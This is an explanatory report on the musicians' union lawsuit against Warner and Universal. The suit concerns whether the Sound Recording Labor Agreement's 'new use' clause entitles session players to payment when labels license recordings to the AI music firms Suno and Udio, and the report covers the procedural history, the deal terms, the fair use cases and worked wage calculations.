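# Warner Music's bid to dismiss the musicians' union lawsuit over its AI deals

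## What is the dispute about, and where does it stand?

*American Federation of Musicians v. Warner Music Group* is a lawsuit about whether session musicians share in the money that record labels earn by licensing recordings to artificial intelligence companies. The union (AFM) filed it on 5 June 2026 in the US District Court for the Southern District of New York, in Manhattan (case number 1:26-cv-04760). It accuses Warner and Universal of licensing its members' recordings to two AI music companies, Suno and Udio, without paying or crediting the players and without telling the union which recordings the licences include. The claim is based on a labour contract, the Sound Recording Labor Agreement (SRLA), rather than copyright. Both record companies want Judge Edgardo Ramos to dismiss the case before the court considers any evidence. No ruling, settlement or further hearing had become public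 by 6 December 2026.

### The parties

The American Federation of Musicians, in its *Complaint and Jury Trial Demand*, describes itself as the world's largest organisation representing musicians, with tens of thousands of professionals across North America. The Labor Heritage Foundation, in *‘Human Made, Human Paid’* (2026), puts the number at more than 80,000. The union bargains over recording work for instrumentalists, session leaders, arrangers, orchestrators and copyists. The SRLA also counts anyone who makes a computer, sequencer or synthesizer play music as a musician.

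In June 2024 the three major record companies, Universal, Warner and Sony, sued Suno and Udio, whose services generate audio from written prompts, for copying their recordings to train AI models. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025. Warner settled with Udio in November and with Suno days later, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US musicians’ union files amended lawsuit against Universal and Warner*. Sony has settled with neither, and the AFM has not sued it. Suno and Udio hold the licences at issue but are not defendants either, as PYMNTS noted when the union filed.

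### Who owns a recording, and what its players earn

A piece of recorded music carries two copyrights, one in the composition and one in the recorded performance. The American Federation of Musicians' (AFM) agreements don't cover the composition. The record label usually owns the copyright in the recording, and in its *Sound Recording Labor Agreement Musician Packet* (2026), a guide for players, the union tells members that their employer should be the company that owns that copyright. A session musician is therefore paid a wage for the work but owns no part of the recording.

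The standard unit of that work is a three-hour session, which may yield no more than 15 minutes of finished music. An ordinary player earns $488.29 for it. In the United States the label adds a pension contribution of 14.09 per cent of wages and, for the first job of the day, $30 towards health cover, so that one player costs it about $587. The session's leader earns double the basic wage. So does a musician who plays alone. On a recording with an approved low budget the fee falls to $274.32. A player who records one part and then layers another over it collects the wages that the label would have paid two people. (The idea of paying for a session that might otherwise have taken place returns in the clause at the centre of this case.)

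The leader writes the song titles, the hours and the players' names on a B-4 report form, which also serves as the invoice. The label then has 15 business days to pay. The song titles on the form also help establish whom a label owes when it later reuses the track.

In an earlier lawsuit, the American Federation of Musicians (2015) said the SRLA requires labels to share set portions of certain revenues, including sales revenue, with the musicians the union represents. But a session player has no individual agreement with the label that gives them a share of whatever the recording earns.

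A royalty artist does have such an agreement. The AFM uses the term for a musician or band with a record deal that pays a royalty of at least 3 per cent of a record's suggested retail price. The SRLA gives that artist one basic session fee per song for the recording work itself, and the label may include the fee in the advance it pays on signing.

Even a record deal doesn't make an artist the owner of the recordings, and session players have an even weaker claim to ownership. Cheryl James and Sandra Denton of the rap group Salt-N-Pepa sued Universal's recording company to win back rights in their early recordings, using a part of the copyright statute that lets authors end old transfers. They lost in the trial court. As Loeb & Loeb's *James v. UMG Recordings, Inc* (2026) explains, the judge read their agreements to mean that the two had never legally authored the recordings, so they had no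 rights to reclaim.

In a footnote to its 10 July letter to Judge Ramos, Warner Music Group (2026) wrote that AFM members do not hold the copyrights, "so their right to payment, if any, is purely contractual." The union does not dispute that its members lack the copyrights. The American Federation of Musicians' *First Amended Complaint and Jury Trial Demand* (2026), the current version of its claim, alleges that the labels own or exclusively control the copyrights in the recordings. Playing on a track therefore does not entitle musicians to sue the labels, Suno or Udio for infringement. Their only basis in this lawsuit for claiming payment for AI use is the SRLA.

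According to Complete Music Update's *Warner Music insists ‘new use’ clause in union agreement doesn’t mean musicians* (2026), the majors have promised to seek consent from featured artists and songwriters for some AI uses, chiefly voice clones and mash-ups, but apparently plan to include everyone by default in general training. People in the business assume that the labels will decide by themselves what royalty artists get from that training, and that session musicians will get nothing.

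### A claim under a collective contract

The SRLA is a collective contract, which means that a union negotiates it with employers and its terms apply to everyone who does the work it covers. It sets minimum fees and working conditions for recordings made in the United States and Canada. A label joins by signing a letter of acceptance before it hires anyone. The current agreement dates from March 2023 and was due to expire on 31 January 2026, but the two sides extended it to 31 July while they bargained over the next one. The AFM sued during the extension.

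The union relies on Article 21, under which a label that uses a recording "for a purpose not covered by this Agreement" must pay the musicians what another AFM agreement would require for that purpose. The union argues that licensing recordings to train AI models and generate new audio is such a use. Warner answers that no AFM agreement covers AI, so Article 21 requires no payment.

Many collective contracts send disputes like this to a private arbitrator, but the parties agree, as they do on few other points, that the SRLA has no arbitration procedure. The AFM told Judge Ramos that it was "compelled to come to court", according to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG asks court to dismiss US musicians’ union lawsuit*. The union sued under section 301 of the Labor Management Relations Act (29 U.S.C. § 185), which lets unions and employers sue each other in federal court over labour contracts.

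The AFM asks the court for:

- a declaration that the labels broke the SRLA by failing to pay musicians for the use of their recordings on Suno's and Udio's platforms;
- a declaration that they also broke it by withholding information about the licences;
- damages for the musicians, in an amount to be determined at trial;
- interest from before and after judgment, and the union's legal fees and costs.

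The AFM has also demanded a jury trial. It does not name a sum, propose a royalty rate or ask the court to halt the licences. Press accounts, including Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music asks court to dismiss US musicians’ lawsuit*, have described the suit as a demand for a share of the licence revenue and settlement money, as did Warner in its letter. The AFM complains that the labels shared neither with the players, but its formal request leaves open how a court should calculate the damages, and that omission is a major point in Warner's defence.

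### A letter in July, a motion in August

A motion to dismiss asks a judge to end a case at the start, on the ground that the alleged facts, even if true, would give the plaintiff no legal claim. The judge hears no testimony at this stage, but reads the complaint and the contract it relies on to decide whether the plaintiff has stated a claim "that is plausible on its face". This standard wording appears in *Waite v. UMG Recordings, Inc* (2020), from the US District Court for the Southern District of New York. The AFM does not yet have to show that its reading of Article 21 is correct, and it argues that a plausible reading is enough for the case to proceed.

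Under the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Individual Practices of Judge Edgardo Ramos* (2019), a party must request a conference before moving to dismiss, in a letter of no more than three pages that gives the basis for the motion. The other side has three business days to reply under the same page limit. The request suspends the deadline for answering the complaint, and the judge sets a new one at the conference.

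Warner's filing of 10 July was a letter of this kind. It filled the three pages and asked for a conference about an "anticipated motion to dismiss" and a pause in discovery. Music Business Worldwide reported in its headline that Warner had asked the court to dismiss the lawsuit, though its article correctly described a request for a conference. Mixmag ran a similar headline, *Warner Music asks court to throw out musicians' union lawsuit*. Warner's side did not file the motion until five weeks later, after the defendants had changed.

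| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 5 June | The AFM files its complaint against Warner Music Group Corp. and Universal Music Group, Inc. |
| 7 July | Universal requests a pre-motion conference |
| 10 July | Warner Music Group Corp. requests a conference and a stay of discovery |
| 21 July | Judge Ramos holds the conference; he lets the AFM amend its complaint and lets both companies move to dismiss |
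| 24 July | The AFM files the amended complaint, with Warner Records and Atlantic in place of Warner Music Group Corp. |
| 5 August | Universal files its motion to dismiss |
| 14 August | Warner Records and Atlantic file theirs |
| 4 September | The AFM files its opposition to both motions |
| 11 September | Briefing is due to close |

The AFM answered the July letters with its own. *AFM insists ‘new use’ clause in its musicians agreement applies to AI* (Complete Music Update, 2026) reports that the union called the labels' reading of the contract "nonsensical" and argued that even if the clause is ambiguous, the judge should let the case proceed. At the conference, Judge Ramos pressed both sides on whether the SRLA already requires payment or leaves it to negotiation, but he did not rule. He set 14 August as the deadline for the labels' opening briefs, and Universal filed nine days early.

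### The wrong Warner

Before addressing the meaning of Article 21, Warner argued in its July letter that the AFM had sued the wrong company. Warner Music Group Corp. is a holding company that owns record labels but is not one itself. According to the letter, it never signed the SRLA and owns no copyrights. It was also not among the companies that sued Suno and Udio in 2024, "and thus does not have licenses" with them. Warner found two of its labels listed as signatories in the published copy of the agreement: Warner Brothers Records (since renamed Warner Records) and Atlantic Recording Corp. A parent company does not ordinarily become a party to a contract just because it owns a company that signed it. Warner called the point "alone enough to dismiss the complaint" against it.

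The AFM had alleged the opposite in June, that the parent had been a signatory "for all relevant times". Rather than contest the point, it told the court that it would amend. On 24 July it replaced the parent with Warner Records, Inc. and Atlantic Recording Corp., alleging that each had signed the SRLA and owns or controls the copyrights in its catalogue. It kept Universal Music Group, Inc. as the third defendant.

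The amended complaint, which entered the docket as document 28 on 24 July, lists the two labels in its caption and omits the parent. Music Business Worldwide's later article, *US musicians’ union files opposition to Universal and Warner motions to dismiss*, wrongly places the parent's removal in August.

The holding-company argument changed the named defendant but decided nothing about pay. Some Warner company must have granted the licences, but Warner did not identify which. The group announced the Suno deal under its own name, and the union now alleges that the two labels licensed the recordings.

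The AFM changed little else. It kept the sentence that Warner had quoted as an admission, that use of recordings in generative AI models "is not a purpose covered by the SRLA." The union had little choice, because Article 21 applies only to purposes that the SRLA does not cover. It therefore has to plead that AI is one of those purposes, which concedes the first step of Warner's defence.

### What the stay of discovery keeps hidden

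Discovery is the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side can compel the other to produce documents and answer questions under oath. Warner asked Judge Ramos to postpone it until he ruled on dismissal. It argued that the complaint had serious defects, that the union would make broad, burdensome demands involving "sensitive AI licensing negotiations and terms", and that waiting would not harm the AFM. The judge paused discovery and encouraged the two sides to keep bargaining.

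As a result, the union has not been able to use the lawsuit to obtain the licences, so it cannot establish how much Suno and Udio paid, how the money is split between past copying and future use, or which recordings the deals cover. Without a list of recordings, nobody can use the session reports to work out which musicians have a claim. The AFM alleges that the deals include thousands of recordings made under the SRLA. That is quite possible given the size of the catalogues, but the union makes the claim "on information and belief", meaning that it believes this but cannot yet verify it.

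The AFM makes most of its allegations about the deals on information and belief, relying largely on press releases and news reports. In one paragraph, it alleges that Udio will receive future payments alongside Universal, although Udio is supposed to be paying for the recordings. This is presumably a mistake, and the AFM did not correct it when it amended the complaint. In July, Warner objected that all the material allegations against it rested on information and belief. The objection has some force as a matter of pleading, but it is awkward for Warner to raise it while asking to keep the licences from the union. The AFM also claims that the SRLA required the labels to supply much of this information without a lawsuit.

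The secrecy probably matters less to the motions than to any later stage of the case. The labels' main argument concerns the wording of the SRLA, which Judge Ramos can read without seeing a licence. Calculating damages or establishing whether a particular player appears on a licensed track would likely require the licences themselves.

The AFM has also sought information by filing a charge on 27 July with the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that polices bargaining between unions and private employers. The agency's docket, NLRB's *Warner Records, Inc., Atlantic Recording Corp., Sony Music Entertainment, UMG Recordings, Inc* (2026), records an allegation that the companies refused to provide information, and lists the case as open. The charge is separate from the lawsuit and covers more companies, including Sony and Hollywood Records.

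Judge Ramos was reviewing the motions in mid-September, according to *AFM Union Battles UMG and Warner Over AI Licensing Payouts* (Houghton, 2026). If he denies them, discovery can begin, and the labels may have to disclose the terms of the AI deals and which recordings they handed over. If he grants them in full, the musicians' hopes of payment shift to the talks over the next SRLA, which the union expected to resume in November. He could also divide the case. The AFM pleads a single breach of contract but accuses the labels of failing both to pay and to give notice. Even if he finds no duty to pay, he could still find that the labels had to tell the union what they had licensed.

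## What did Warner and Universal license to Suno and Udio?

Universal has licensed recordings and songs to Udio, and Warner has licensed its music to both Udio and Suno. The licences allow the AI companies to train models, and they support planned services in which fans rework existing tracks. Suno trained its current models partly on Warner recordings. The record companies' press releases, the AI companies' statements and the earlier copyright suits answer some of the union's questions, but not its question about money.

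### How recordings become a music generator

A music generator is a computer model made up of billions of numbers, called parameters, which determine the sound it produces in response to a request. Nobody sets these numbers by hand. Training adjusts them by running the model over a very large collection of recordings, so that they come to reflect patterns in how music of a given kind sounds. The labels set out the steps in UMG Recordings' *Amended Complaint* (2025), the later version of their suit against Udio:

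1. The company copies a vast number of recordings, along with data describing them.
2. It removes material it doesn't want and puts the rest into standard formats.
3. It makes further copies, encoded in a form that the model can process.
4. It runs the model over those copies, adjusting the parameters until the model can generate audio of a similar kind.

The labels were Udio's opponents when they wrote this, but the outline is a standard one.

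A user then types a description, such as a jazz song about New York, and may add lyrics. Within seconds Udio returns two new audio files, or outputs. An output isn't supposed to copy anything in the training collection, although a model fitted too closely to its training data (overfitting) may reproduce parts of it. The model trains on the bassist's playing as well as the singer's voice, but an ordinary output doesn't identify the recordings or musicians that contributed to it.

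The labels' best-known example comes from their 2024 complaint against Suno. They entered a prompt asking for 1950s rock and roll, rockabilly and twelve-bar blues with an "energetic male vocalist". According to the American Federation of Musicians' account of the example, the prompt produced 29 outputs evoking the sound and feel of Chuck Berry's "Johnny B. Goode", though it didn't name Berry or the song.

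Some of the labels' tests on Udio were more leading. In one, they typed "my tempting 1964 girl smokey sing hitsville soul pop" and supplied lyrics by the Temptations. Udio returned a track called "Sunshine Melody", with the same chords as "My Girl" in one section and a very similar melody. The labels explained that they specified lyrics to bring out such resemblances, so the test is better evidence of what Udio had copied than of what its customers usually receive. The labels used it to support their claim that Udio had copied recordings for training. They told the court that they were not, for the time being, alleging that the outputs themselves infringed copyright.

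### The lawsuits of June 2024

The three majors sued Suno in Boston and Udio in Manhattan on 24 June 2024. Seven Warner companies were plaintiffs against Udio, including Warner Records Inc. and Atlantic, the two labels the AFM is now suing. One of the tracks the plaintiffs accused Udio of imitating, Green Day's "American Idiot", belongs to Warner Records. This makes the union's choice of defendants look reasonable, though it doesn't prove that either label granted the later licences.

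The labels alleged that the AI companies had copied decades of popular music without permission and were selling subscriptions to the resulting services. Before the suit, Udio told the labels that its training data was a trade secret and that its copying was fair use, which US copyright law permits without a license. To decide whether a use is fair, courts weigh its purpose, the nature of the original work, how much of it was used, and the effect on its market.

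On that last factor, the labels wrote at length about harm to human musicians. Udio was reportedly producing ten files a second, or 864,000 a day, two months after its launch. UMG Recordings and the other plaintiffs warned that machine-made tracks could "ultimately drown out the genuine sound recordings" used to build the service, and complained that Udio neither credited nor paid the human artists. In the Suno case, they added that AI tracks dilute the royalty pools from which artists earn their living. The AFM now quotes that passage against them.

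Since then the AI companies have conceded much of the copying. Suno said in a court filing that it had trained on "essentially all music files of reasonable quality" on the open internet, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US appeals court rejects ‘fair use’ defense over AI training* (2026). In October 2025 the labels added a claim that Udio had obtained recordings by "stream ripping", which means bypassing YouTube's encryption to download audio that the site offers only for streaming. Udio has admitted taking audio from YouTube for training but denies that this was unlawful.

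### Three settlements in four weeks

Universal signed that October complaint and settled with Udio about three weeks later. Warner's two settlements followed in November.

| | Universal and Udio | Warner and Udio | Warner and Suno |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced in 2025 | 30 October | 19 November | 25 November |
| Past copying | "Compensatory legal settlement" | Litigation resolved; no mention of payment | Litigation settled; no mention of payment |
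| Stated scope | Recordings and songs | Recordings and songs | "Licensed models"; rights not itemised |
| Artists' choice | Not mentioned in the release | Voices and compositions | Names, images, likenesses, voices and compositions |
| Existing service | Stays open in a "walled garden" | Stays open as a closed system | Current models run until new ones replace them |

Universal Music Group (2025) announced a subscription service for 2026, running on AI trained on "authorized and licensed music". Until then, Udio's existing product would keep users' creations inside its platform. Udio caused a backlash when it stopped customers from downloading the songs they had made, according to The Republic's *Warner Music and AI startup Udio settle copyright battle*. Universal's release did not mention a choice for artists, but Udio promised in a post to its users, *A New Era of Music*, that artists would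 set permissions for what people could create with their voices and styles.

Announcing its deal with Udio, Warner Music Group (2025) described remixes, covers and new songs using the voices and compositions of those who "choose to participate", and said that artists and songwriters would be credited and paid. The Suno deal changed the product more. Warner Music Group (2025) said that Suno would launch licensed models in 2026, retire the old ones, and allow only paying users to download songs, up to a cap. Suno also bought Songkick, a concert-listings service, from Warner.

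Warner promised artists an opt-in for the use of their names, likenesses, voices and compositions in new AI songs, but did not offer them control over whether a recording is used for training. In *A new chapter in music creation*, Suno's chief executive, Mikey Shulman, similarly described an opt-in for new "creation experiences" with Warner artists, separate from a generation of models built on "high-quality licensed music". A session guitarist's contribution is in the recording, and usually involves no use of the guitarist's name, voice or compositions. None of the three announcements includes a choice or a payment for session musicians.

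### What the union alleges, and what has since come out

The AFM alleges on information and belief that the labels took money for past copying, that they will keep earning from the licences, and that Suno and Udio may keep building on models trained before any licence existed. It also alleges that the labels licensed a substantial part of their catalogues. That would make these blanket licences, which each cover all or much of what a label owns.

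Universal called its settlement with Udio "compensatory", which implies that Udio gave it something for the infringement claims over past copying. Warner said only that its disputes were over. It may have received a lump sum, or accepted future licence fees instead. Any payment for past copying fits the union's contract claim less easily than the rest of the money. Suno and Udio took the recordings without asking, so it is harder to argue that the labels were the ones using them.

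The evidence for continuing revenue is much stronger, and most of it appeared after the union amended its complaint. Jack Brody, Suno's chief product officer, confirmed that the company's agreements include revenue sharing with rights holders but would not give the terms, according to Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026). He also told Engadget that the partnership "starts generating revenue for our partners" on the day the new models launch (*Suno trained its v6 AI music models with help from Warner*).

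Warner's chief executive, Robert Kyncl, told staff in a note that the company's "artists and songwriters" would share in revenue from Suno's more than two million paying subscribers. The note, reported in Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters* (2026), gave no formula and did not mention session players. In *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue*, Constantin (2026) was more sceptical about the timing, writing that labels get paid at once while artists must wait for a product that does not yet exist. Both accounts could be right if artists receive a general share of subscription revenue now and money from the opt-in features later, but nobody has published the terms that would settle it.

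It is unknown whether the labels licensed the models trained before the deals for interim use or only agreed not to sue over them. Warner openly agreed that Suno could keep running its old models until the new ones were ready, and Suno did so for more than nine months. Udio's existing service also stayed open under both of its settlements. The union's broader claim, that later models derive from the old ones, now looks weaker for Suno. Brody said that the new generation, v6, was "trained entirely from scratch" on different data, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music* (2026). The old models still had some influence, because Suno carried over technical lessons and records of which of two generated versions its users preferred, but this is very different from reusing the recordings themselves.

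All the important financial terms are still secret. eNCA's *Universal says struck first licensing deal for AI music* notes that Universal and Udio did not specify theirs, and Warner gave no figures for either of its deals. The public doesn't know the size of any settlement payment, the royalty rates, whether there are guaranteed minimums, or how each label divides the income. Suno's size gives a rough idea of what is at stake. Its annual recurring revenue had passed $300 million by February 2026, and investors valued it at $5.4 billion in June. The National Music Publishers' Association also announced a deal with Udio in June 2026. The association's president, David Israelite, called it the first to "value songs and sound recordings equally" in AI training, but he did not give the value.

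### What Suno's licensed models do now

Suno launched v6 on 9 September 2026 and said it would retire all its earlier models. v6 comes in a main version, a less predictable one called v6-wild for musicians who want to experiment, and a smaller free one. Users can start from text, audio, an image or a video, change one lyric without regenerating the whole song, and combine the vocals from one of their generated songs with the drums from another. Suno still blocks direct requests for a song that imitates a known artist or track.

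Suno used Warner's recordings to train v6, but v6 subscribers don't get access to Warner's catalogue the way Spotify subscribers do. MusicRadar's *Suno has rebuilt its AI music models from scratch with licensed music* reports Suno's confirmation that the training data included licensed recordings from Warner and from BMG, a German-owned music company that had never sued it. Suno has not said which recordings it used, or how many. Its confirmation removes one doubt from the AFM's case, because it shows that Warner recordings went into a commercial AI model under licence. The union still has to show that its members played on those recordings.

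Brody said that v6 contains no data from Universal or Sony, and Universal is still suing Suno. The union's claim against Universal is therefore based on Universal's deal with Udio.

### Starstruck

Udio's licensed service will reportedly be a phone app called Starstruck, aimed at ordinary fans rather than professional producers. The name and most of the details come from Water & Music's *A scoop on Udio's upcoming app, Starstruck*, an account of a webinar. Rights holders would earn a royalty each time a fan creates something. Music Business Worldwide's *Udio’s licensed AI music app will be called Starstruck* describes four modes, all limited to artists and songwriters who opt in:

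- **Cover** produces a version of a song in another artist's style, for example a Taylor Swift song as Charli XCX might perform it.
- **Reimagine** keeps the lyrics and replaces the music.
- **Remix** changes the genre or style of an existing recording.
- **Create** sets the user's own lyrics to a chosen artist's voice, within limits on topic, language and style.

The AFM cites reports that users must select an artist and recording before they start, and that the participating rights holders will own the results. It argues that this goes well beyond distributing an existing recording. The design also matters for any eventual payment to musicians, because with Remix, Udio would know which recording a fan had chosen, and a label could find the players in the session report. General training does not link an output to a particular session.

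Udio planned to launch the app in 2026. In September, Kyncl still listed Udio among the partners whose fan platforms had yet to launch. It is unclear whether Starstruck has opened since.

### Sony keeps suing

Sony is the only major label still suing Udio. Judge Alvin Hellerstein, who is hearing the case in Manhattan, refused to let Sony add 30,442 recordings it had identified from Udio's training data, which limits the suit to 333 works. A court can award up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge denies Sony Music bid to add over 30,000 recordings*, so the maximum is about $50 million. Adding the recordings would have raised it to roughly $4.6 billion. The judge has allowed Sony's YouTube claim to proceed. Both sides were expected to seek a ruling on fair use without a trial after exchanging documents, a stage due to end on 25 August.

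Sony and Universal's joint case against Suno in Boston is potentially far larger. The labels first sued over 560 recordings, then asked in May 2026 to add 61,026 more after learning in discovery that Suno had used millions of their recordings. In August they added a stream-ripping claim. Suno admitted on 1 September that it had obtained YouTube audio for training, but it disputes the labels' right to bring that claim and accuses them of anticompetitive conduct. Fact discovery was due to close on 30 September. By early September, there had been no ruling on fair use in either case.

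Sony has not rejected licensing altogether. Rob Stringer, the chairman of its music group, told investors in 2025 that it would share all its AI revenue with artists and songwriters, "whether from training or related to outputs". He too left session musicians out of the promise.

### Fair use and the musicians' contract

Ross Intelligence, a start-up that has since closed, built a search engine for court opinions to compete with Thomson Reuters' Westlaw. Its contractor used thousands of Westlaw headnotes, short summaries of legal points, to write about 25,000 training memos. In the most important recent decision on fair use, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia held on 29 September 2026 that this was not fair use. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and stressed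 that Ross wanted to compete directly with the company whose work it had copied.

Before the ruling in the Ross case, the record industry's trade association joined the music publishers in telling the court that training on copyrighted works to build a competing product "cannot qualify as fair use". Ross lost even though its customers saw only passages from court opinions, never the headnotes. That seems bad for Udio, which defends its training as a back-end process "invisible to the public".

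But the decision doesn't bind the courts in New York or Massachusetts, and the judges noted that Ross's system found existing text and did not generate anything new. Lawyers expect litigants to test the reasoning in other AI cases almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, which denies copyright to wording when an idea can be expressed in very few ways. That objection is stronger for a one-sentence statement of law than for a studio recording.

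These rulings affect what a licence is worth. If AI companies are allowed to train on recordings without permission, they have little reason to pay for training, though they would still want consent to use an artist's voice or to offer remixes of a particular track. If they need permission, the labels can charge much more in the next round of deals. Both sides agreed to the 2025 settlements while this was still uncertain.

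The SRLA is a separate promise from the labels to the musicians who played on the recordings, and what Article 21 requires does not depend on whether Suno could lawfully have used those recordings without paying. Even if the courts eventually decide that training is fair use, Warner will still have sold licences and collected money for them. Either way, Judge Ramos will have to read the contract to decide whether any of that money belongs to the musicians.

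## How does the musicians' contract pay for new uses of a recording?

When a label puts a recording to a new use, the musicians who played on it usually receive what they would have earned if the label had originally hired them for that use. The rate comes from the AFM contract that covers the new use, such as the film agreement for a film or the commercials agreement for an advertisement. For some uses, such as video games and mobile apps, the SRLA sets its own rate, and most of that money goes into collective funds rather than to the musicians who played.

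The exact wording comes from the American Federation of Musicians' *Sound Recording Labor Agreement* (2020), the full text for February 2017 to January 2020. The union and the labels amended it in a 2023 memorandum. The union's *Sound Recording Labor Agreement Signatory Packet*, a guide for labels revised in 2026, summarises the current terms and repeats most of the older prices.

### What counts as a record

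Article 1's definition of a record includes discs, tapes, digital audio files and every other kind of device that plays back sound, even those that "may come into existence" later, so the contract covers new formats. When listeners moved from compact discs to streaming, the labels were still distributing records, so session players could not claim a second wage for the change. Labels instead pay small percentages of their sales and streaming revenue into funds for musicians.

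A new technology that is just another way of delivering recorded music to listeners is therefore not a new use, and the SRLA already covers it. The AFM is not relying on this definition, because it has pleaded that generative AI falls outside the SRLA.

Under Article 8, a label may call a session under the SRLA only to make a record, a concert DVD or a traditional music video. It can't hire players at record rates to score a film, because film work has its own AFM contract and wages. Without a rule on reuse, a film producer could avoid those wages by licensing a finished record. Article 16 covers the reverse case. When a label puts music made under another AFM contract on a record, and that other contract requires payment, the players receive the basic SRLA session fee.

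The musicians cannot veto a new use. Article 26 makes the label the author and owner of the recording, with the right to exploit it in media "now known or hereafter invented". Article 21 requires the label to pay for some of these uses and to report them to the union first, on a form called Exhibit F.

### Using a track on another record

Article 20 covers reuse in the same medium. A label may reissue a recording without paying the players another wage if the content is identical and the new record serves the same purpose as the old one. It may also remix or remaster the track, or translate the lyrics, without paying extra. The signatory packet gives compilations and "best of" albums as examples.

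If the label changes the content in other ways, it generally has to pay the original musicians as though it were recording them again. The packet's example is a track re-released with an added string section. At the current session rate, each ordinary player on the original would receive $557.09, including the pension contribution. The label does not owe another health contribution. The American Federation of Musicians told members that these session rates stay in force until the two sides negotiate and ratify an increase, so they did not lapse when the contract extension ended in July.

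A few other uses, including sampling and backing tracks, have separate terms. Under Article 7, a musician whose recorded playing accompanies a touring act, but who is not on stage, earns $170 a show plus pension. The act can instead pay the musician $5,000 for six months of shows or $9,000 for a year, also plus pension.

### The general clause, part by part

Article 21(a) covers every new use for which the SRLA does not set a price. It applies when a label uses a recording "for a purpose not covered by this Agreement", if the musicians made the recording under any SRLA since January 1954. The clause does not list these purposes, and it is not limited to technologies that existed when the parties wrote it.

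The article's title refers to use in "Other Mediums", and a 2011 side letter describes a new use as use in another medium, but the article's operative words refer to purpose. The difference rarely matters, because a film is both another medium and another purpose. AFM Local 655's *Member Benefits* (2025), a guide from one of the union's branches, gives a broader definition than the contract does: any use other than the one for which the musicians originally recorded. Under that definition, streaming an album made for vinyl in 1975 is arguably a new use, but under the contract it is not, because streaming is a purpose that the SRLA covers.

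The money goes to "those musicians who rendered services in the recording". Arrangers, orchestrators and copyists qualify along with the players. According to the packet, everyone on the track qualifies even if the new user removes their part. For example, an advertiser that keeps only the drums from a song still owes the string players. Local 655 says royalty artists are entitled to a full new-use payment too.

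The amount depends on a hypothetical session. A label, or whoever pays on its behalf, would work it out like this:

1. Identify the new purpose, for example a cinema film.
2. Find the AFM agreement for that purpose that is in force at the time of the new use.
3. Suppose that the musicians had originally made the recording under that agreement.
4. Pay each of them what the agreement would have required, including pension contributions but leaving out health contributions.

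Under the second step, the players on a 1965 record earn today's film rate, not the 1965 rate, when a producer uses the record now. The licence fee doesn't affect their wage, so they would receive the same amount whether the producer paid the label $50,000 or $500,000.

Article 21(a) covers an open-ended range of uses but sets no dollar amount or percentage, so the price always comes from another source. In its amended complaint, the American Federation of Musicians (2026) emphasises the clause's scope, presenting it as protection for musicians when recordings "are used in new and unexpected ways". The union's everyday explanations use more familiar examples. *SRLA Licensing Provisions*, a short web guide, and the signatory packet both describe a pop song used in a commercial, and Local 655 adds film and television. The union has a contract for each of these uses, so the examples show how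 the calculation works but not how to apply it to a use that has no contract.

### A record in a film

Suppose a producer licenses a song recorded with five session players for a cinema film and pays the label more than $7,500. Below that amount, a cheaper rule applies. Above it, the American Federation of Musicians' *Basic Theatrical Motion Picture Agreement of 2024*, which Walt Disney Pictures, Paramount and other studios signed, covers this new use.

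AFM Local 47, the union's Los Angeles branch, lists the session rates in *Recording Musicians Wage Scales for Independent Theatrical Motion Pictures and Television Films* (2024). Musicians in smaller groups earn more each. From 3 May 2026 to 30 April 2027, a session of up to three hours pays $392.31 per musician in a group of 35 or more and $451.19 per musician in a group of 23 or fewer. The employer adds 11.99 per cent for pension. The branch published these rates in advance, and its *Theatrical Motion Pictures & Television Film Forms & Scales* page confirms that the previous scheduled rise, of 4 per cent in May 2025, took effect.

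Each of the five players would therefore receive $451.19 in wages and $54.10 in pension contributions, or $505.29 altogether. The total for all five is about $2,526, before any premiums for leading the session or playing more than one instrument. The cost per player is slightly less than for a new record session because the film rate is lower.

This is an estimate, because the wage for a song used in a film may differ from the ordinary session rate. The film agreement has a separate article on music recorded under another American Federation of Musicians (AFM) contract, and the union's *New Use Agreements* describes the payment for a song in a film as a specific wage bargained in the film agreements. Local 655 also tells members that a film placement can bring further income from secondary markets.

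### A record in an advertisement

Article 21(a) can bring in a whole system of payments, not just a session fee, as it does for commercials. The union treats every domestic commercial as a full new use, however small the licence. The players receive an initial payment and then more for each further period the commercial runs.

AFM Local 47's *AFM Commercial Announcements Agreement Wage Summary* dates the rates from December 2019, under an agreement that renews every 60 days unless one side ends it. They were still current on 27 August 2025, according to a rate sheet from the payroll company XR Extreme Reach (2025).

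An ordinary player earns $133.01 for a one-hour commercial session, the shortest on the sheet. An initial use fee of $37.69 covers the first 13 weeks of broadcasting. After that, each 13-week period on television or radio costs $99.76 per advertisement. If a song ran in one television advertisement for a year, a player would earn $469.98, or about $555 with the 18.15 per cent pension contribution.

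The same sheet also lists a 13-week fee of $99.76 for "dubbing" and "conversion", which a payroll company might apply from the start when the music already exists. Four such periods would cost about $471 with pension. Either way, the price depends on where and for how long the advertisement runs. Initial use for a year across television, radio, the internet and foreign markets costs $1,301.78 per player before pension, on top of any session fee.

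### The uses with their own prices

Paragraphs (b) to (g) of Article 21 replace the hypothetical session with set rates for particular uses. The parties negotiated these rates over time, mostly as percentages of what the label earns from the licence. Most of the money goes to the Special Payments Fund (SPF), which pays session musicians out of a common pool; the Music Performance Trust Fund (MPTF), which pays for free public concerts; and the union's pension fund.

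The table gives the rates from the 2017 text, followed by any differences in the union's current summary. A "contingent" licence produces income that depends on sales, such as a payment for each copy of a game.

| Use | Payment in the 2017 text | Who receives it | Current summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video game, flat fee under $30,000 | 3% of the fee | Pension fund (2%) and MPTF (1%) | Same rate |
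| Video game, flat fee of $30,000 or more | $198 each, plus premiums and 14.17% pension | Named musicians other than royalty artists | Same, but no pension percentage given |
| Video game, contingent licence earning under $30,000 in five quarters | 3.25% of income | Pension fund (2.25%) and MPTF (1%) | Same rate |
| Video game, contingent licence earning $30,000 or more in five quarters | $198 each, plus premiums and 14.17% pension | Named musicians | Excludes royalty artists; no pension percentage given |
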